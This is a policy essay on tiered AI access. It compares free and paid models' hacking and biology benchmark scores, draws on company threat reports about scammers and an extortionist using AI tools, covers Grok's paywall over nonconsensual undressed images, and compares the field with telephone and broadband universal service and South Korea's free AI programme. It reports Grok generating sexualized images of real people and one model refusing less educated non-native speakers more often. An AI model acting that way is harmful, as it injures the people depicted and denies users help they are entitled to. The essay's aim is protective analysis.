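| ExploitBench | 44.66% | 82.62% | 100% |
| SEC-Bench Pro | 48.50% | 68.85% | 85.4% |
| Attacks on flaws disclosed in June to August 2026 | 0% | 5.5% | 31.5% |
| Sandbox Bench, targets beaten | 1 of 22 | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |

The paid model is far ahead of the free one in the first two rows. But OpenAI warns that the ExploitBench scores may be too high, because the old flaws it uses may have been in the models' training data. To reduce this problem, OpenAI built the test in the third row from recent flaws. On that test, Sol's lead over Luna almost disappears, and the large gap is between Astra and the other two.

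Tests on new flaws and tests on old flaws are relevant to different victims. An attacker needs new flaws to get into a bank that installs every update, and neither Luna nor Sol is much use for that. Old flaws are enough against a clinic that has not updated its software for a year, so a free model's ability to exploit them is a concern even if it comes partly from memory.

The free model's scores can also change quickly. The September version of Luna scored 34.2% on SEC-Bench Pro, and the version that free users got about two weeks later scored 48.50%. Sol gained less than three points. OpenAI may have run the two tests under different conditions, so Luna's gain may not come entirely from new ability.

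These scores also overstate what an ordinary user can do. OpenAI runs its models at maximum effort in such tests, while free users face tight limits on long tasks, as well as filters and refusals.

### One risk rating for both models

OpenAI rates both Sol and Luna "High" in hacking, below the Critical level that Astra reached. A model at the High level removes an obstacle to large-scale attacks, for instance by carrying out a whole operation against a reasonably well-protected target without human help. OpenAI gave the whole GPT-5.6 family this rating in July, including Luna, the cheapest model. It kept the rating in August when it made Luna the free default, so risky abilities are not limited to paying users.

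The same rating covers biology and chemistry, where the free model is closer to the paid one. OpenAI uses four tests as indicators and sets a threshold for each.

| Test | High threshold | Luna | Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting virology experiments | 31% | 49.1% | 50.6% |
| Questions about laboratory protocols | 54% | 34.9% | 44.4% |
| Practical know-how and troubleshooting | 80% | 69.2% | 79.2% |
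| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | 38.6% | 45.3% |

Both models pass two of the four thresholds, and they are only 1.5 points apart on virology. Answering questions is much easier than doing the laboratory work, so a score above a threshold doesn't show that a novice could make a weapon. But if the models' knowledge provides uplift, free users get most of it.

Two models with the same rating can differ greatly, since "High" covers everything from the threshold up to Critical. OpenAI decided that Luna did not need separate tests for Critical biological ability because it had scored below the older GPT-5.6 Sol on all four indicators. In hacking, the Critical rating separates OpenAI's models, so the dividing line is between $0 and $20, the price of the cheapest individual plan with Astra. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduced a more specialised model in November, which the company sells through its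 programme for approved defenders.

### What the threat reports leave out

AI companies publish reports on the criminals and propagandists they have banned, and these ought to show which plans abusers use. OpenAI's case studies describe the people behind the accounts in detail. Some Cambodian swindlers, for example, gave their occupation as "scammer" when they asked ChatGPT for tax advice. Another group claimed to work for a company in Hong Kong, where traditional Chinese characters are normal, but OpenAI inferred from its working hours and its use of simplified characters that it was in mainland China.

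OpenAI refers to these people's "ChatGPT accounts" without saying whether they were free, Plus or Business. The dating agency also included one API customer, who almost certainly paid, because OpenAI charges developers for what they use. The agency needed the API to run an automated chatbot that greeted victims as a flirtatious receptionist, while its staff used ordinary accounts for writing and translation. This is too little evidence to estimate how common abuse is on each tier, but it shows that one criminal group can use several kinds of access for different jobs.

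In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude Code, its programming agent, to steal data from at least 17 organizations and demand ransoms, some above $500,000. Claude Code was not part of the free plan, so the criminal must have had some kind of paid access, perhaps through another person's account.

The published cases are also a small selection. The June 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* contains ten cases, at a time when ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users. Companies choose cases that are new or instructive, and they can only report abuse that they detect. Careless scammers who reveal what they do are easier to detect than careful ones.

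Since the companies know which plan each banned account was on, they could publish the number of bans per million users on each plan, by type of abuse, without revealing their methods or anyone's identity. These rates would be far better than the current guesses, but still an imperfect estimate of bad intent, because a company that monitored one plan more closely would find more abuse there even if abuse was equally common on every plan.

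The reports provide some evidence about uplift, which suggests a modest effect for propaganda. In one operation with links to Russia, some posts written by ChatGPT got tens of thousands of views, while others from the same batch got almost none. OpenAI attributes the difference mainly to how popular the posting accounts already were. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) likewise finds that abusers were adding AI to existing methods to work faster and make fewer mistakes. For fraud, a small improvement may be enough, because a gang that can already reach thousands of people will earn more if its messages no longer look foreign.

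### Payment as a deterrent and an identity check

A fee could reduce misuse by making it less profitable. For a professional criminal, however, the cost is trivial. Messages that the dating swindlers pasted into ChatGPT suggest that they were dealing with hundreds of victims at a time and taking thousands of dollars a day, though OpenAI could not verify this. Suppose such a gang has 300 victims and exchanges 50 short messages a day with each:

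300 × 50 × $0.007 = $105 a day with GPT-6 Sol

With Luna, the same messages would cost about $5 a day. If the gang takes $3,000 a day, Sol would cost 3.5% of its income. OpenAI halved the API prices of Sol and Luna in September (Pogorelec, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol and Luna arrive with 50% lower API prices*). Lower prices help honest developers in the same way, and nobody can design a price cut that excludes scammers.

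A fee excludes people who expect to gain little from access, so it deters a crime less the more profitable that crime is. It stops both a bored teenager who wants to play a cruel joke and a student in Lagos who wants help with chemistry, but a fraudster with steady earnings pays it without much thought.

Payment might also work as a weak identity check. A bank normally knows who holds a card, so a payment can give the police a lead. Payment also makes a ban harder to get around, because a banned subscriber may need a new card, while a banned free user can often return with just a new email address. This makes the limit of three attempts in the earlier example more realistic.

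But a successful payment shows only that a card works, and the user may not be its owner. Criminals use stolen cards, prepaid cards and accounts bought from other people. Even when the card is the user's own, the payment record helps only if somebody notices the abuse, asks the company for the record and acts on it. That is difficult when the victim is in Indonesia, the suspect in Cambodia and the company in California.

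Using payment as an identity check also harms honest people. The World Bank estimates that about 1.3 billion adults have no bank or mobile-money account. A company that treated a card as proof of good faith would exclude them for being poor or living far from a bank.

### Grok's paywall

In January 2026, xAI put a paywall on a feature of its chatbot, Grok, that people were already abusing. In late 2025 and early 2026, users of the social network X, which has Grok built in, could reply to a photograph of a real person and ask Grok for an undressed version, which Grok would post publicly. Researchers found that Grok was producing thousands of sexualized images an hour without the subjects' consent, according to Nolan (2026).

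*Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, extrapolated this figure from a sample, so "about 23,000" would be more accurate.

On 9 January, Grok began telling users that only paying subscribers could generate and edit images. According to TechSpot, the theory was that subscribers would behave because X had their names and card details. X users could still get round the restriction without paying. The separate Grok app kept making images for everyone, but it did not post them publicly.

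The number of explicit deepfakes that Grok produced on X fell noticeably, according to a news report carried by LexisNexis. This is some evidence that a paywall can reduce abuse, but it is hard to say by how much, because abuse that moved to the app would no longer be visible and governments were threatening action at the same time. The number of subscribers was not public either, so nobody outside the company could tell whether subscribers misused Grok less often than other users or were just fewer in number.

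Regulators and governments did not accept the paywall as a solution. A spokesperson for the British prime minister said it insulted victims by turning the ability to make unlawful images into a premium service. The European Commission's spokesperson said the Commission did not want to see such images, whether or not the user paid. Ofcom, the British regulator, had made what it called urgent contact with X before the paywall, according to Bernama's *Musk's Grok Curbs AI Image Editing Usage After Deepfakes Backlash* (2026). Simmons & Simmons' *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act* reports that Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January, three days after the paywall.

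On 14 January, X announced a block on editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing such as bikinis, including for paying subscribers. It kept the paywall, which it described as a way of holding abusers accountable. In terms of the risk model, the paywall reduced the number of users and perhaps the share willing to abuse the feature, but it did not reduce the chance that an abusive request would succeed, so subscribers could still get abusive pictures until X restricted the edits themselves.

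A fee probably deterred more people here than it would in fraud, because most of the users had nothing to gain except amusement. The fee also gave the company a bad incentive, since the company would earn money from anyone who subscribed for this purpose. The harm to the person in the photograph was the same whether or not the abuser had paid.

The case also exposed a gap in how companies assess risk. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to identify and reduce the risks their services create. Vergnolle found that X's three annual reports did not discuss Grok at all, and that one of them classed the spread of child abuse images as a low risk. In the reports, X treated the protection of minors mainly as a matter of age checks and children's access to the platform. These measures do not protect a child who has never had an account but whose picture a relative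 has posted.

Understaffing may have been a more serious weakness than the lack of a fee. Vergnolle cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, while the service was growing toward an estimated 83.5 million monthly users. Ofcom was still publishing updates on its investigation in October 2026 (Ofcom, 2026). A European ban on AI tools that undress people, whether free or paid, took effect in December.

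### Open-weight models as a substitute

People who are banned or refused by one company can look for another model. OpenAI reports that a user with links to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a propaganda campaign against Japan's prime minister, and ChatGPT refused. The user later asked it to edit status reports suggesting that the campaign had gone ahead without its help. The wider operation involved at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts, and AI models, many of them Chinese, running on its own computers.

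A banned user can also go to another company. A year earlier, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) described people who had used, or tried to use, models from both OpenAI and another American lab in the same operations. But every company that runs its own model can refuse requests, watch for abuse and close accounts. Once someone has downloaded an open-weight model, its developer can do none of these things, and the person can retrain the model to refuse far fewer requests.

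The value of a safeguard therefore depends on what people do after it stops them:

harm prevented = harm blocked × (1 − share who switch × quality of the substitute)

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 60% of blocked users switch to an open-weight model. If that model is 80% as useful for fraud as the safeguarded one, the safeguard prevents 52% of the harm blocked users would have caused through fraud. If it is 10% as useful for a severe attack, the safeguard prevents 94% of the harm they would have caused that way.

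The difference between the two cases is realistic. Small open-weight models have been good at writing persuasive love letters for some time. Attacking recently discovered flaws is much harder, as the low scores of Luna and Sol show. Restrictions therefore achieve most for the strongest models, and only while open-weight models remain behind. If the lag is still about three months, as Epoch AI estimated in 2025, restrictions on a new ability mainly give defenders time to prepare.

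Safeguards on free chatbots can be useful even though criminals could download another model instead. The Cambodian gangs kept using ChatGPT for bookkeeping and staff reports as well as for messages to victims, although its rules forbid fraud and OpenAI was banning gangs like theirs. Running a good open-weight model takes suitable hardware and some skill, and a gang that is busy and not very technical may prefer a familiar product. While the gang uses that product, the company behind it can find the gang, ban it and warn others, but the company gets no evidence from a gang that runs its own model.

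Strict identity checks on free tiers would drive away some criminals who are currently easy to detect, along with many honest users who cannot or will not identify themselves. A free tier with good monitoring may expose more fraud than one that few people can join. How much this protects people depends on how quickly the company acts, because detecting a gang after six months does not help those it has already harmed.

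### Victims with little defence

Swindlers want victims who have money. One gang that OpenAI described in 2025 looked for American men in their forties who worked in medicine, and approached them with comments about golf. The Indonesian adverts used the keywords "golf", "yachts" and "fine dining". This targeting fits Blank and Lutz's finding that online harm is not concentrated at the bottom of the social scale.

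Other gangs look for people who are already in trouble. OpenAI banned accounts whose users posed as law firms, offered to recover money people had lost to earlier fraud, and charged them fees in advance. FBI officials warned that this type of fraud targets vulnerable people, particularly the elderly.

The same loss also harms some victims much more than others. A letter from the dating swindlers demanded 20.5 million rupiah from one man. OpenAI gives this as $12,000, but at the exchange rate of the time it was about $1,200. That is roughly a quarter of the average annual income in Indonesia and about 1.5% of the average in the United States. A risk model that adds up dollars would treat a $1,200 loss as equal in both countries, and would direct a company's attention to countries where criminals can take the most.

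Protection for scam victims also varies by country. Since October 2024, British banks have had to refund up to £85,000 to most people whom criminals trick into making a domestic transfer. Many countries have no comparable rule, so victims there bear the whole loss.

AI may also be removing a protection that speakers of smaller languages used to have. To cheat them, a foreign gang once needed staff who could write convincing Indonesian, Khmer or Igbo. The fake law firms used ChatGPT most often to translate messages to and from their victims. As models improve in more languages, they become more useful to speakers of those languages, but they also make those speakers easier to cheat from abroad. This can happen even where few people use AI, so a country can receive much of the harm before it gets much of the benefit.

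Small organizations have a similar problem with hacking. The victims of the criminal who used Claude Code included health-care providers, emergency services and religious institutions, few of which have the security staff of a bank. Their exposure depends heavily on how fast they repair known flaws. When a manufacturer publishes a fix, attackers can study it to find the flaw, and a model that does well on ExploitBench can help them. A hospital remains exposed to this kind of attack until it installs the fix, which could take six months rather than a week if its only technician has other duties.

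The programmes that give defenders early access could temporarily widen this gap. If they lead to thousands of new fixes, organizations that update quickly will become safer, but slow ones will be more exposed because the published fixes give attackers clues to the flaws. The slow ones would still be better off once they caught up, since attackers might have found many of the flaws anyway. But a clinic that runs old software from a company that has closed will never get a fix, and an attacker may need only a free model that is good at exploiting old flaws.

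## Where comparisons with telephone and broadband policy hold and fail

People who want governments to narrow the gaps in AI access often compare AI with older networks. eSchool News' *The digital divide redux* (2026) calls AI the new broadband, and Axios likens its uneven spread to that of electricity a century ago. These comparisons matter because they suggest that governments could reuse existing remedies, such as subsidies, price rules and bans on discrimination. But legislators designed those remedies for services that carry whatever customers send, whereas a chatbot writes its own answers and refuses some requests.

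### Telephones for everyone, power for farms

*Universal service* is the policy of bringing a basic communications service to everyone at an affordable price. The US Communications Act of 1934 set the goal of making wire and radio communication available, "so far as possible, to all the people of the United States". For decades AT&T, the regulated company that ran most of the telephone network, charged businesses and long-distance callers extra and kept home lines cheap. The share of households with a telephone rose from 37% in 1940 to 93% in 1980.

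The government broke up AT&T in 1984, which weakened that arrangement. A year later the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecommunications regulator, started Lifeline, a discount on poor households' telephone bills. The discount is now $9.25 a month in most places and also covers broadband.

In 1996 Congress replaced the hidden subsidies with open ones. Section 254 of the U.S. Code's *Title 47—Telecommunications* requires companies that carry calls between states to pay into a fund, and sets the principle that rural customers should get services and prices "reasonably comparable" to those in cities. The fund supports Lifeline, rural networks, rural health care, and E-Rate, which gives discounts to schools and libraries, according to *Universal Service*, a page by the fund's administrator, USAC. DLA Piper's *Supreme Court upholds FCC’s Universal Service Fund authority* (2025)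 puts the fund at more than $8 billion. Opponents argued that Congress had unlawfully handed its powers to the FCC, but the Supreme Court upheld the scheme 6–3 in June 2025, according to SCOTUSblog's *Schools, Health & Libraries Broadband Coalition v. Consumers’ Research* (2025).

The results are harder to judge than the legal position. More than nine in ten households already had a telephone before Lifeline existed, though the FCC's *Universal Service* credits the fund with helping to connect virtually every American to the telephone network. In 2015 the US Government Accountability Office criticised the FCC for never evaluating the programme, and cited research suggesting that many poor households would have bought a telephone without the discount.

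Rural electrification was a clearer success. In 1930 nearly 90% of urban homes had electricity but only about 10% of farms did, according to Axios, because private companies saw little profit in running long lines to a few customers. From 1935 the Rural Electrification Administration lent money for those lines, mostly to farmer-owned cooperatives. By the mid-1950s more than 90% of farms had electricity, and borrowers repaid nearly all the loans.

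### Equal treatment of customers and websites

A *common carrier* is a business, such as a railway or a telephone company, that must serve anyone who pays and may not discriminate unreasonably between customers. *Net neutrality* applies a similar idea to the internet by barring broadband companies from blocking, slowing or favouring particular websites.

Whether the FCC can impose net neutrality depends on two definitions in the 1996 law. A *telecommunications service* transmits information the user chooses "without change in the form or content". An *information service* offers a capability for "generating, acquiring, storing, transforming, processing" information, among other things. Companies are common carriers only when they provide telecommunications services, and the FCC has repeatedly reclassified broadband from one category to the other.

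| Year | Decision on broadband | Common-carrier rules |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | FCC: information service | No |
| 2015 | FCC: telecommunications service | Yes |
| 2018 | FCC: information service | No |
| 2024 | FCC: telecommunications service | Yes, but a court suspended them |
| 2025 | Appeals court: information service | No |

In *In re MCP No. 185* (2025), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit ruled that broadband companies offer only an information service. The court no longer had to defer to the FCC's reading of the law, because the Supreme Court had ended that practice in 2024. As Inside Global Tech's *Sixth Circuit Strikes Down FCC Net Neutrality Rules* (2025) explains, the FCC will generally have no direct role in regulating broadband unless Congress acts.

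A chatbot fits the definition of an information service much better than a broadband line does, since "generating" is the first capability the definition lists. Treating ChatGPT as a common carrier would almost certainly require a new law.

Net neutrality would also do little for people on free AI plans. It required broadband companies to treat all lawful websites equally, but it let them charge more for a faster line. A version for AI would therefore allow both the $20 plan and the $200 plan, but it would forbid companies to refuse lawful requests because of their subject. Many safeguards do this, so they would be banned. Getting free users a better model would require universal service instead.

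### Free Basics

*Zero-rating* means that a mobile operator does not charge for the data some services use. In 2015 Facebook and the operator Reliance Communications brought a zero-rated service to India. The service, later called Free Basics, gave free access to Facebook and a selection of simple websites. Facebook argued that a little internet was better than none and that many users would soon pay for the rest. Critics replied that Facebook would decide what poor people could see, and that websites outside the selection would struggle to compete.

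In February 2016 India's telecommunications regulator banned operators from charging different prices for data depending on its content, except in emergencies. Facebook withdrew Free Basics, its restricted free service, from India but kept it in other countries. That September a new operator, Jio, entered the market with months of free data, and the price war that followed brought the full internet to hundreds of millions of Indians. Few poor countries have a market large enough to attract such an investor, so the ban might have harmed people more elsewhere. But in India, at least, poor people could get online without a restricted free service.

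Free chatbots have revived this dispute, although GPT-6 Luna lets its users ask about anything and restricts them to a weaker model. A closer parallel to zero-rating appeared in 2025, when two Indian operators gave customers free subscriptions to paid AI plans. Airtel offered 12 months of Perplexity, and Jio offered 18 months of Google's plan. These customers got a better model than other free users, but their telephone company had chosen the AI provider, and with it the filters and privacy terms. The Indian ban covers data prices, so it does not prevent such bundles.

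### What carries over

AI use is often metered, as prepaid mobile data is. Jonathan Donner, who studies mobile internet use in poorer countries, found that people with prepaid data "dip and sip" instead of browsing freely. In *Is Compute the New Airtime?*, he expects the same habit with AI. This has since become less true of simple questions to ChatGPT, because text chat is now unlimited, but file uploads, strong models and agents still have usage limits. People who worry about reaching those limits will experiment less, and so learn less about what the service can do.

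Mobile operators eased the problem by selling airtime in very small amounts for cash. A column in eSchool News proposes that AI companies sell day passes, for instance to a student polishing one term paper. Fifty short exchanges with GPT-6 Sol would cost only about $0.35 in computing at the developer price. But card fees could take a large part of such a small sale, and a student without a card could not buy the pass at all, so day passes would also need to be sold for cash. The column also proposes abolishing free plans to get rid of advertising, which would hurt anyone who cannot pay even small amounts.

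AI also arrives late where profit is low, as telephone and broadband did, but the unprofitable markets are different. Once a village has internet access, a chatbot company spends almost nothing extra to reach it. The expense comparable to running a long line to a remote farm is collecting text and testing a model in a language whose speakers have little money. The developers who made as many models for Breton as for Igbo presumably saw more funding or prestige in Breton. A lending scheme like the one for farms would fit this problem poorly, because nobody can charge Igbo speakers a monthly fee for a model's support of their language. Grants for data and testing would probably work better.

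The economic case for subsidy is weaker for AI than it was for telephones. Every new telephone subscriber made the network more useful to existing subscribers, who could call one more person. A person's ChatGPT account does not become more useful when a neighbour gets one, and it may become less useful if both are applying for the same job. Subsidies for AI therefore have to be justified by fairness, or by benefits such as better schooling and easier access to public services.

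### A subsidy with filters attached

American school internet policy attaches safety conditions to government subsidies for access. Under the U.S. Code, a school that wants E-Rate discounts on internet access must certify that it monitors what minors do online. It must also run a filter that blocks obscene images, child pornography and images harmful to minors, and teach pupils about cyberbullying and appropriate behaviour online. An administrator may switch the filter off for an adult who needs unfiltered access for genuine research or another lawful purpose.

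These conditions protect, restrict and monitor pupils. A school that can pay full price can avoid them, while one in a poor area can hardly afford to refuse a discount of up to 90%. This fits the expectation that people with fewer resources get less freedom online. But most American schools take the discount, so pupils in many richer areas have filters too, and the law that introduced the conditions in 2000 does not require schools to track identifiable users.

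The conditions specify the harm, the measure and the exception, so they are a useful model for an AI subsidy. But their content is badly out of date for that purpose. The filter requirement covers only images, so a chatbot that encouraged a pupil to starve herself would not breach it.

### Carrying a message and writing one

A chatbot that drafts a plan for a bank robbery has helped plan it, whereas a telephone company that connects the robbers' call has not. Governments therefore expect AI companies to refuse some requests, while a common carrier could break the law by carrying some lawful messages and refusing others. On this view, a duty to treat everyone alike makes no sense for AI.

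Common carriers were never obliged to accept everything. Railways could impose special conditions on explosives, and American telephone companies now block many calls that look fraudulent. A company can therefore have a duty to treat customers alike and still refuse what is dangerous. For AI, such a duty would mean that two people who ask the same lawful question get equally good answers unless the company has evidence that one of them is a risk. Claude 3 Opus refused less educated non-native speakers of English more often than other users, which would have breached this duty.

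This reply justifies only part of common carriage. A company would still decide which requests are too dangerous, and trusted-access programmes treat people differently on purpose. The duty could make those decisions more open, but a regulator could not use it to work out where to set the limits.

### Stronger models and faster lines

A more capable model can endanger people in a way that faster home broadband rarely does. GPT-6 Astra, for example, is far better than Luna at attacking recently disclosed security flaws. A government that gave everyone the most capable model might therefore help attackers as well as students.

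Faster lines are not perfectly harmless either, since criminals who take over home computers can use fast connections to flood websites with traffic. That is a minor objection. A better one is that universal service never promised everyone the best available service. The U.S. Code defines it as "an evolving level" of service, which the FCC sets after considering four things:

- whether the service is essential to education, public health or public safety;
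- whether a substantial majority of residential customers have chosen to subscribe to it;
- whether companies are deploying it in public networks;
- whether supporting it is in the public interest.

AI does not yet qualify for universal service under the second test. Axios reports that nearly half of American adults use chatbots, which is short of a substantial majority, and only about one in eighteen ChatGPT users worldwide pays. A basic chatbot might pass in a year or two, but Astra would fall far short. A standard based on what most people already have would usually exclude the newest and riskiest models from subsidies.

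But a popular service is not necessarily safe. If prices keep falling, a model with dangerous hacking skills could become an ordinary household product within a few years. Regulators would then have to rely on the public-interest test to exclude it, and the law does not specify how much risk is acceptable. An AI version of the law would need to set an explicit limit on hazardous abilities as well as a minimum set of useful ones.

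### The cost of one more answer

One more call on an idle telephone line costs almost nothing, so a flat monthly discount can pay for unlimited local calls. Every AI reply, however, takes time on scarce chips. The next table shows how many short exchanges Lifeline's $9.25 monthly discount would buy at OpenAI's developer prices.

| Model | Exchanges a month | Exchanges a day |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 26,400 | 880 |
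| GPT-6 Sol | 1,320 | 44 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 264 | 9 |

The telephone subsidy would therefore cover far more conversation with Luna than a person would use, and a comfortable amount with Sol. It would cover few long agent tasks, only nine a month if each one on Astra costs a dollar.

Electricity is the better comparison here, because every unit costs something to produce. Since 2003, South Africa has offered poor households a fixed amount free, usually 50 kilowatt-hours a month, enough for lights and a few small appliances. A government could likewise provide unlimited use of a small model and a monthly allowance of a strong one. It would have to adjust the allowance often, because the price of AI and the uses people find for it change quickly.

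### Who may listen

US wiretap law forbids telephone companies to monitor calls at random, except for mechanical or quality checks. AI companies, by contrast, are under pressure to monitor their users' conversations. When a criminal uses a chatbot to plan an attack, people ask why the company failed to notice, but they wouldn't expect a telephone company to have heard the same plan.

The contrast is real but easy to exaggerate. Since 1994, American telephone companies have had to build their networks so that police with legal authority can listen in. Broadband companies can also learn a lot about their customers. EPIC, a privacy organization that had supported the FCC's rules, says in *Sixth Circuit Rejects FCC Authority Over ISPs* (2025) that the rules would probably have ended the sale of customers' location data without consent. It calls the court's ruling against them a significant blow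 to privacy.

Telephone users have a detailed law on when somebody may listen to their calls, which chatbot users mostly lack. A chatbot user's protection depends largely on the company's own terms, which can change quickly. Anthropic changed its rules on keeping business conversations twice in 2026. Legislators could borrow from wiretap law by allowing automated checks on every message but requiring a specific reason before an employee reads one, a record of each reading, and, except in emergencies, a court order before the police get a copy.

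### Models that nobody can disconnect

A telephone company can cut off a subscriber who makes threats, but the developer of an open-weight model cannot cut off a user who has the whole model on their own computer. Any condition that a government attaches to AI access, such as a filter or an identity check, also stops working once the user has the model.

Telephone and internet regulators have faced a similar problem with encryption. Free software lets two people encrypt their messages so that the company carrying them cannot read them. Governments have not found a way to withdraw that software, though they can still regulate the services most people use. Running a large open-weight model also takes expensive hardware, so many users rent it from a cloud company, which can close their accounts. These controls work for the largest models but not for one that fits on a gaming computer.

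The same weakness also improves access, because a library can download a good model and offer it to readers for the cost of the hardware. No one could copy a telephone exchange this way. The library must then decide, without a safety team, which filters to run and what to record, so a public grant for such a service should probably pay for some expert help.

### Medicines and bank accounts

Systems that ration access by risk may be better guides to safeguards than telephone policy. A pharmacy sells mild painkillers to anyone, requires a prescription for antibiotics and keeps strict records of opioids. Customers cannot pay more to skip the prescription. Similarly, approval for advanced hacking tools depends on who the applicant is and what they do.

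The comparison with medical prescriptions fails on the details. A doctor approves one drug for one patient's condition and can lose a licence for prescribing badly, while an AI company approves an organization for a whole category of work and profits from the sale. Prescriptions also create a divide, since people who cannot afford a doctor cannot get the medicine.

Banks offer a more practical lesson. Anti-money-laundering rules require them to identify customers, which used to shut out people without documents. India now lets such people open a *small account*, which can hold up to 50,000 rupees (about $600) and allows withdrawals of up to 10,000 rupees a month. These limits keep the account useful for wages and shopping but poor for laundering money. An AI company could similarly let anonymous users ask ordinary questions and require identification only before an agent scans other people's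 networks. However, banks can cap risk by limiting amounts of money, while AI companies have no equally good measure because one reply can do more harm than a thousand others.

### South Korea's free national AI

South Korea has gone furthest in treating AI as a public service. Its "AI for All" programme will launch on 15 December 2026, according to The Korea Herald's *AI services developed under govt.-led project to launch Dec. 15* (2026). Three consortia, led by the telephone companies SK Telecom and KT and the messaging company Kakao, will offer every citizen free chatbots and agents with no usage limits.

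South Korea's case for providing free AI resembles the one for universal service. Mahoning Matters' *South Korea launches free AI agent project for all citizens* (2026) reports a survey in which 31.9% of digitally vulnerable people, such as older and poorer Koreans, had used AI, compared with 59.4% of the general public. *전 국민 'AI 사다리' 놓였다* (김, 2026) reports that about 21 million of the country's 23 million generative AI users rely on free versions of foreign services. The government worried that daily limits on those versions would leave their users behind. That argument became weaker in August, when OpenAI removed its limit on free text chat.

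Another argument has become stronger. *AI Will Handle Public Complaints Too* (Kim and Han, 2026) describes the programme as a hedge in case foreign companies raise prices or restrict use. That worry was plausible, because a US directive barring foreign nationals had led Anthropic to take two models offline in June.

The companies must rely mainly on Korean models, and Kim and Han give a target of at least 80%. This helps domestic industry but may give users a lower-quality service. The head of 42Maru, a Korean AI company, told 김 in August that domestic models were not yet good enough to compete with foreign ones. Naver, the country's largest mobile platform, stayed out of the programme, reportedly because the programme's schedule was tight and Naver would have had to use other companies' models (Nam, 2026, *SKT, KT, Kakao consortiums selected for free AI service for public*).

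Computing may be an even tighter constraint. The state is lending the three groups 512 of Nvidia's B200 chips, or one for every 41,000 of the 21 million free users. If all of them switched and had ten short exchanges a day, with replies of 500 tokens, each chip would have to write about 2,400 tokens a second around the clock:

21,000,000 × 10 × 500 ÷ 86,400 ÷ 512 ≈ 2,400

Well-run servers can reach such speeds with large models, but demand peaks during the day and agents use far more. The companies also have their own chips, and Kakao is aiming for only 5 million monthly users by December. TechRadar's opinion piece *Other governments will be watching this closely* still advises governments to focus on access and drop the promise of unlimited use.

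From 2027 the state will pay part of the running costs. At OpenAI's developer prices, ten exchanges a day for 21 million people would cost about $26 million a year with Luna and $530 million with Sol, so the cost depends largely on the quality of the model. The government intends to phase out its support once the services earn money, and it lets the companies charge for some functions if the basic ones stay free. Price tiers could therefore return in a programme meant to make them matter less. Relying on a temporary budget is also risky. In the United States, the Affordable Connectivity Program gave about 23 million households a broadband discount, in most cases up to $30 a month, until the money ran out in 2024.

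### Safeguards in the Korean programme

The programme's rules are much more specific about access than about safeguards. When the ministry scored the companies' presentations, it allotted 50 points to accessibility and plans to win users, 30 to quality, stability and security combined, and 20 to the contribution to Korean industry.

Some protection comes from outside the programme. According to Chambers' legal guide *Fintech 2026* (2026), South Korean law requires developers of advanced AI systems that exceed a certain computing threshold and could seriously affect safety or rights to assess and reduce risks, monitor safety incidents and report the results to the science minister. The country's newer ethics principles call for human intervention where necessary, but the Korea Times' *Korea's AI ethics principles lack binding force, specificity* (2026) criticises them as non-binding and vague.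 For the launch, the ministry has presented privacy and security measures to the companies, according to Telecompaper's *Korea outlines plans for 'AI for Everyone' services from SKT, Kakao and KT*. Digital Today reports that the ministry was still gathering opinions for a national AI safety plan while it pushed the programme forward.

South Korea's AI Safety Institute has tested models from the government programme that supplies much of the technology. In an interview, *김명주 AI안전연구소장 "AI 위험은 이제 시작, 쓰지 않은 사람도 피해자 된다"* (김, 2026), its director, Kim Myung-joo, said the institute cannot approve or stop a release. It only supplies evidence to the companies and the government. Kim also noted that the same model can get different safety results in Korean and in English, which is a good reason for a country to run its own tests.

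The weak rules matter more because these services will act for people as well as talk to them. Nam (2026) reports in *Korea to provide free AI agents for all citizens through messenger, texts* that SK Telecom's agents will handle identity checks, applications for public services and payments. They will also work by telephone and text message for people who struggle with apps. This is good for access, but an 80-year-old who gives instructions by telephone cannot check a form before the agent submits it, and may be less likely than an experienced user to notice a mistake.

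Kim Myung-joo wants AI agents to get a person's approval before any step that is hard to reverse, such as spending money or deleting an important file. He also wants a second AI to monitor the agent, and he wants records that show why something went wrong. The institute plans to open a public website for reporting harm, perhaps in early 2027, after the agents have begun work. If the government made Kim's proposals a condition of its subsidy, as the United States did with internet filters in schools, the people with the least experience would get the protection by default.

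### Other public and subsidised AI

In September 2025 Estonia launched AI Leap, which gives secondary-school pupils AI tools and trains their teachers, starting with about 20,000 pupils. The programme treats skill as part of access, which Lifeline never did. A school can supervise use more closely than a telephone company can, and it can also read more of what pupils write, depending on how it sets up the accounts.

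Swiss public universities took another route that month and published Apertus, an open-weight model that anyone can use or adapt. Its developers filtered personal information and toxic text from the training data. The filtering builds some protection into the model, but the developers cannot monitor people who run their own copies.

In the Stanford Social Innovation Review, Phillip Olla proposes regional "AI utilities" for American charities and small public bodies. Universities, libraries and large non-profits would share computing, bargain with suppliers and provide technical help. The utilities would follow shared governance standards. Olla warns that encryption, separate storage and records for auditors make AI more expensive, so small organizations that handle sensitive case notes might go without these safeguards. A shared utility could spread those costs. The proposal focuses on protecting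 the organizations and their clients and does not explain how a utility would detect a member's employee using it for fraud.

Olla also expected free plans to become slower and more limited in late 2026 and 2027. So far, ChatGPT's free plan has moved to unlimited text but with a smaller model than subscribers get. This makes a subsidy law harder to write, because a promise of "free AI" can stay true while the quality changes. Universal telephone service could define the basic product as a working line, but a public AI programme has to define a minimum quality, test it in the languages people speak, and repeat the test whenever the company changes the model.
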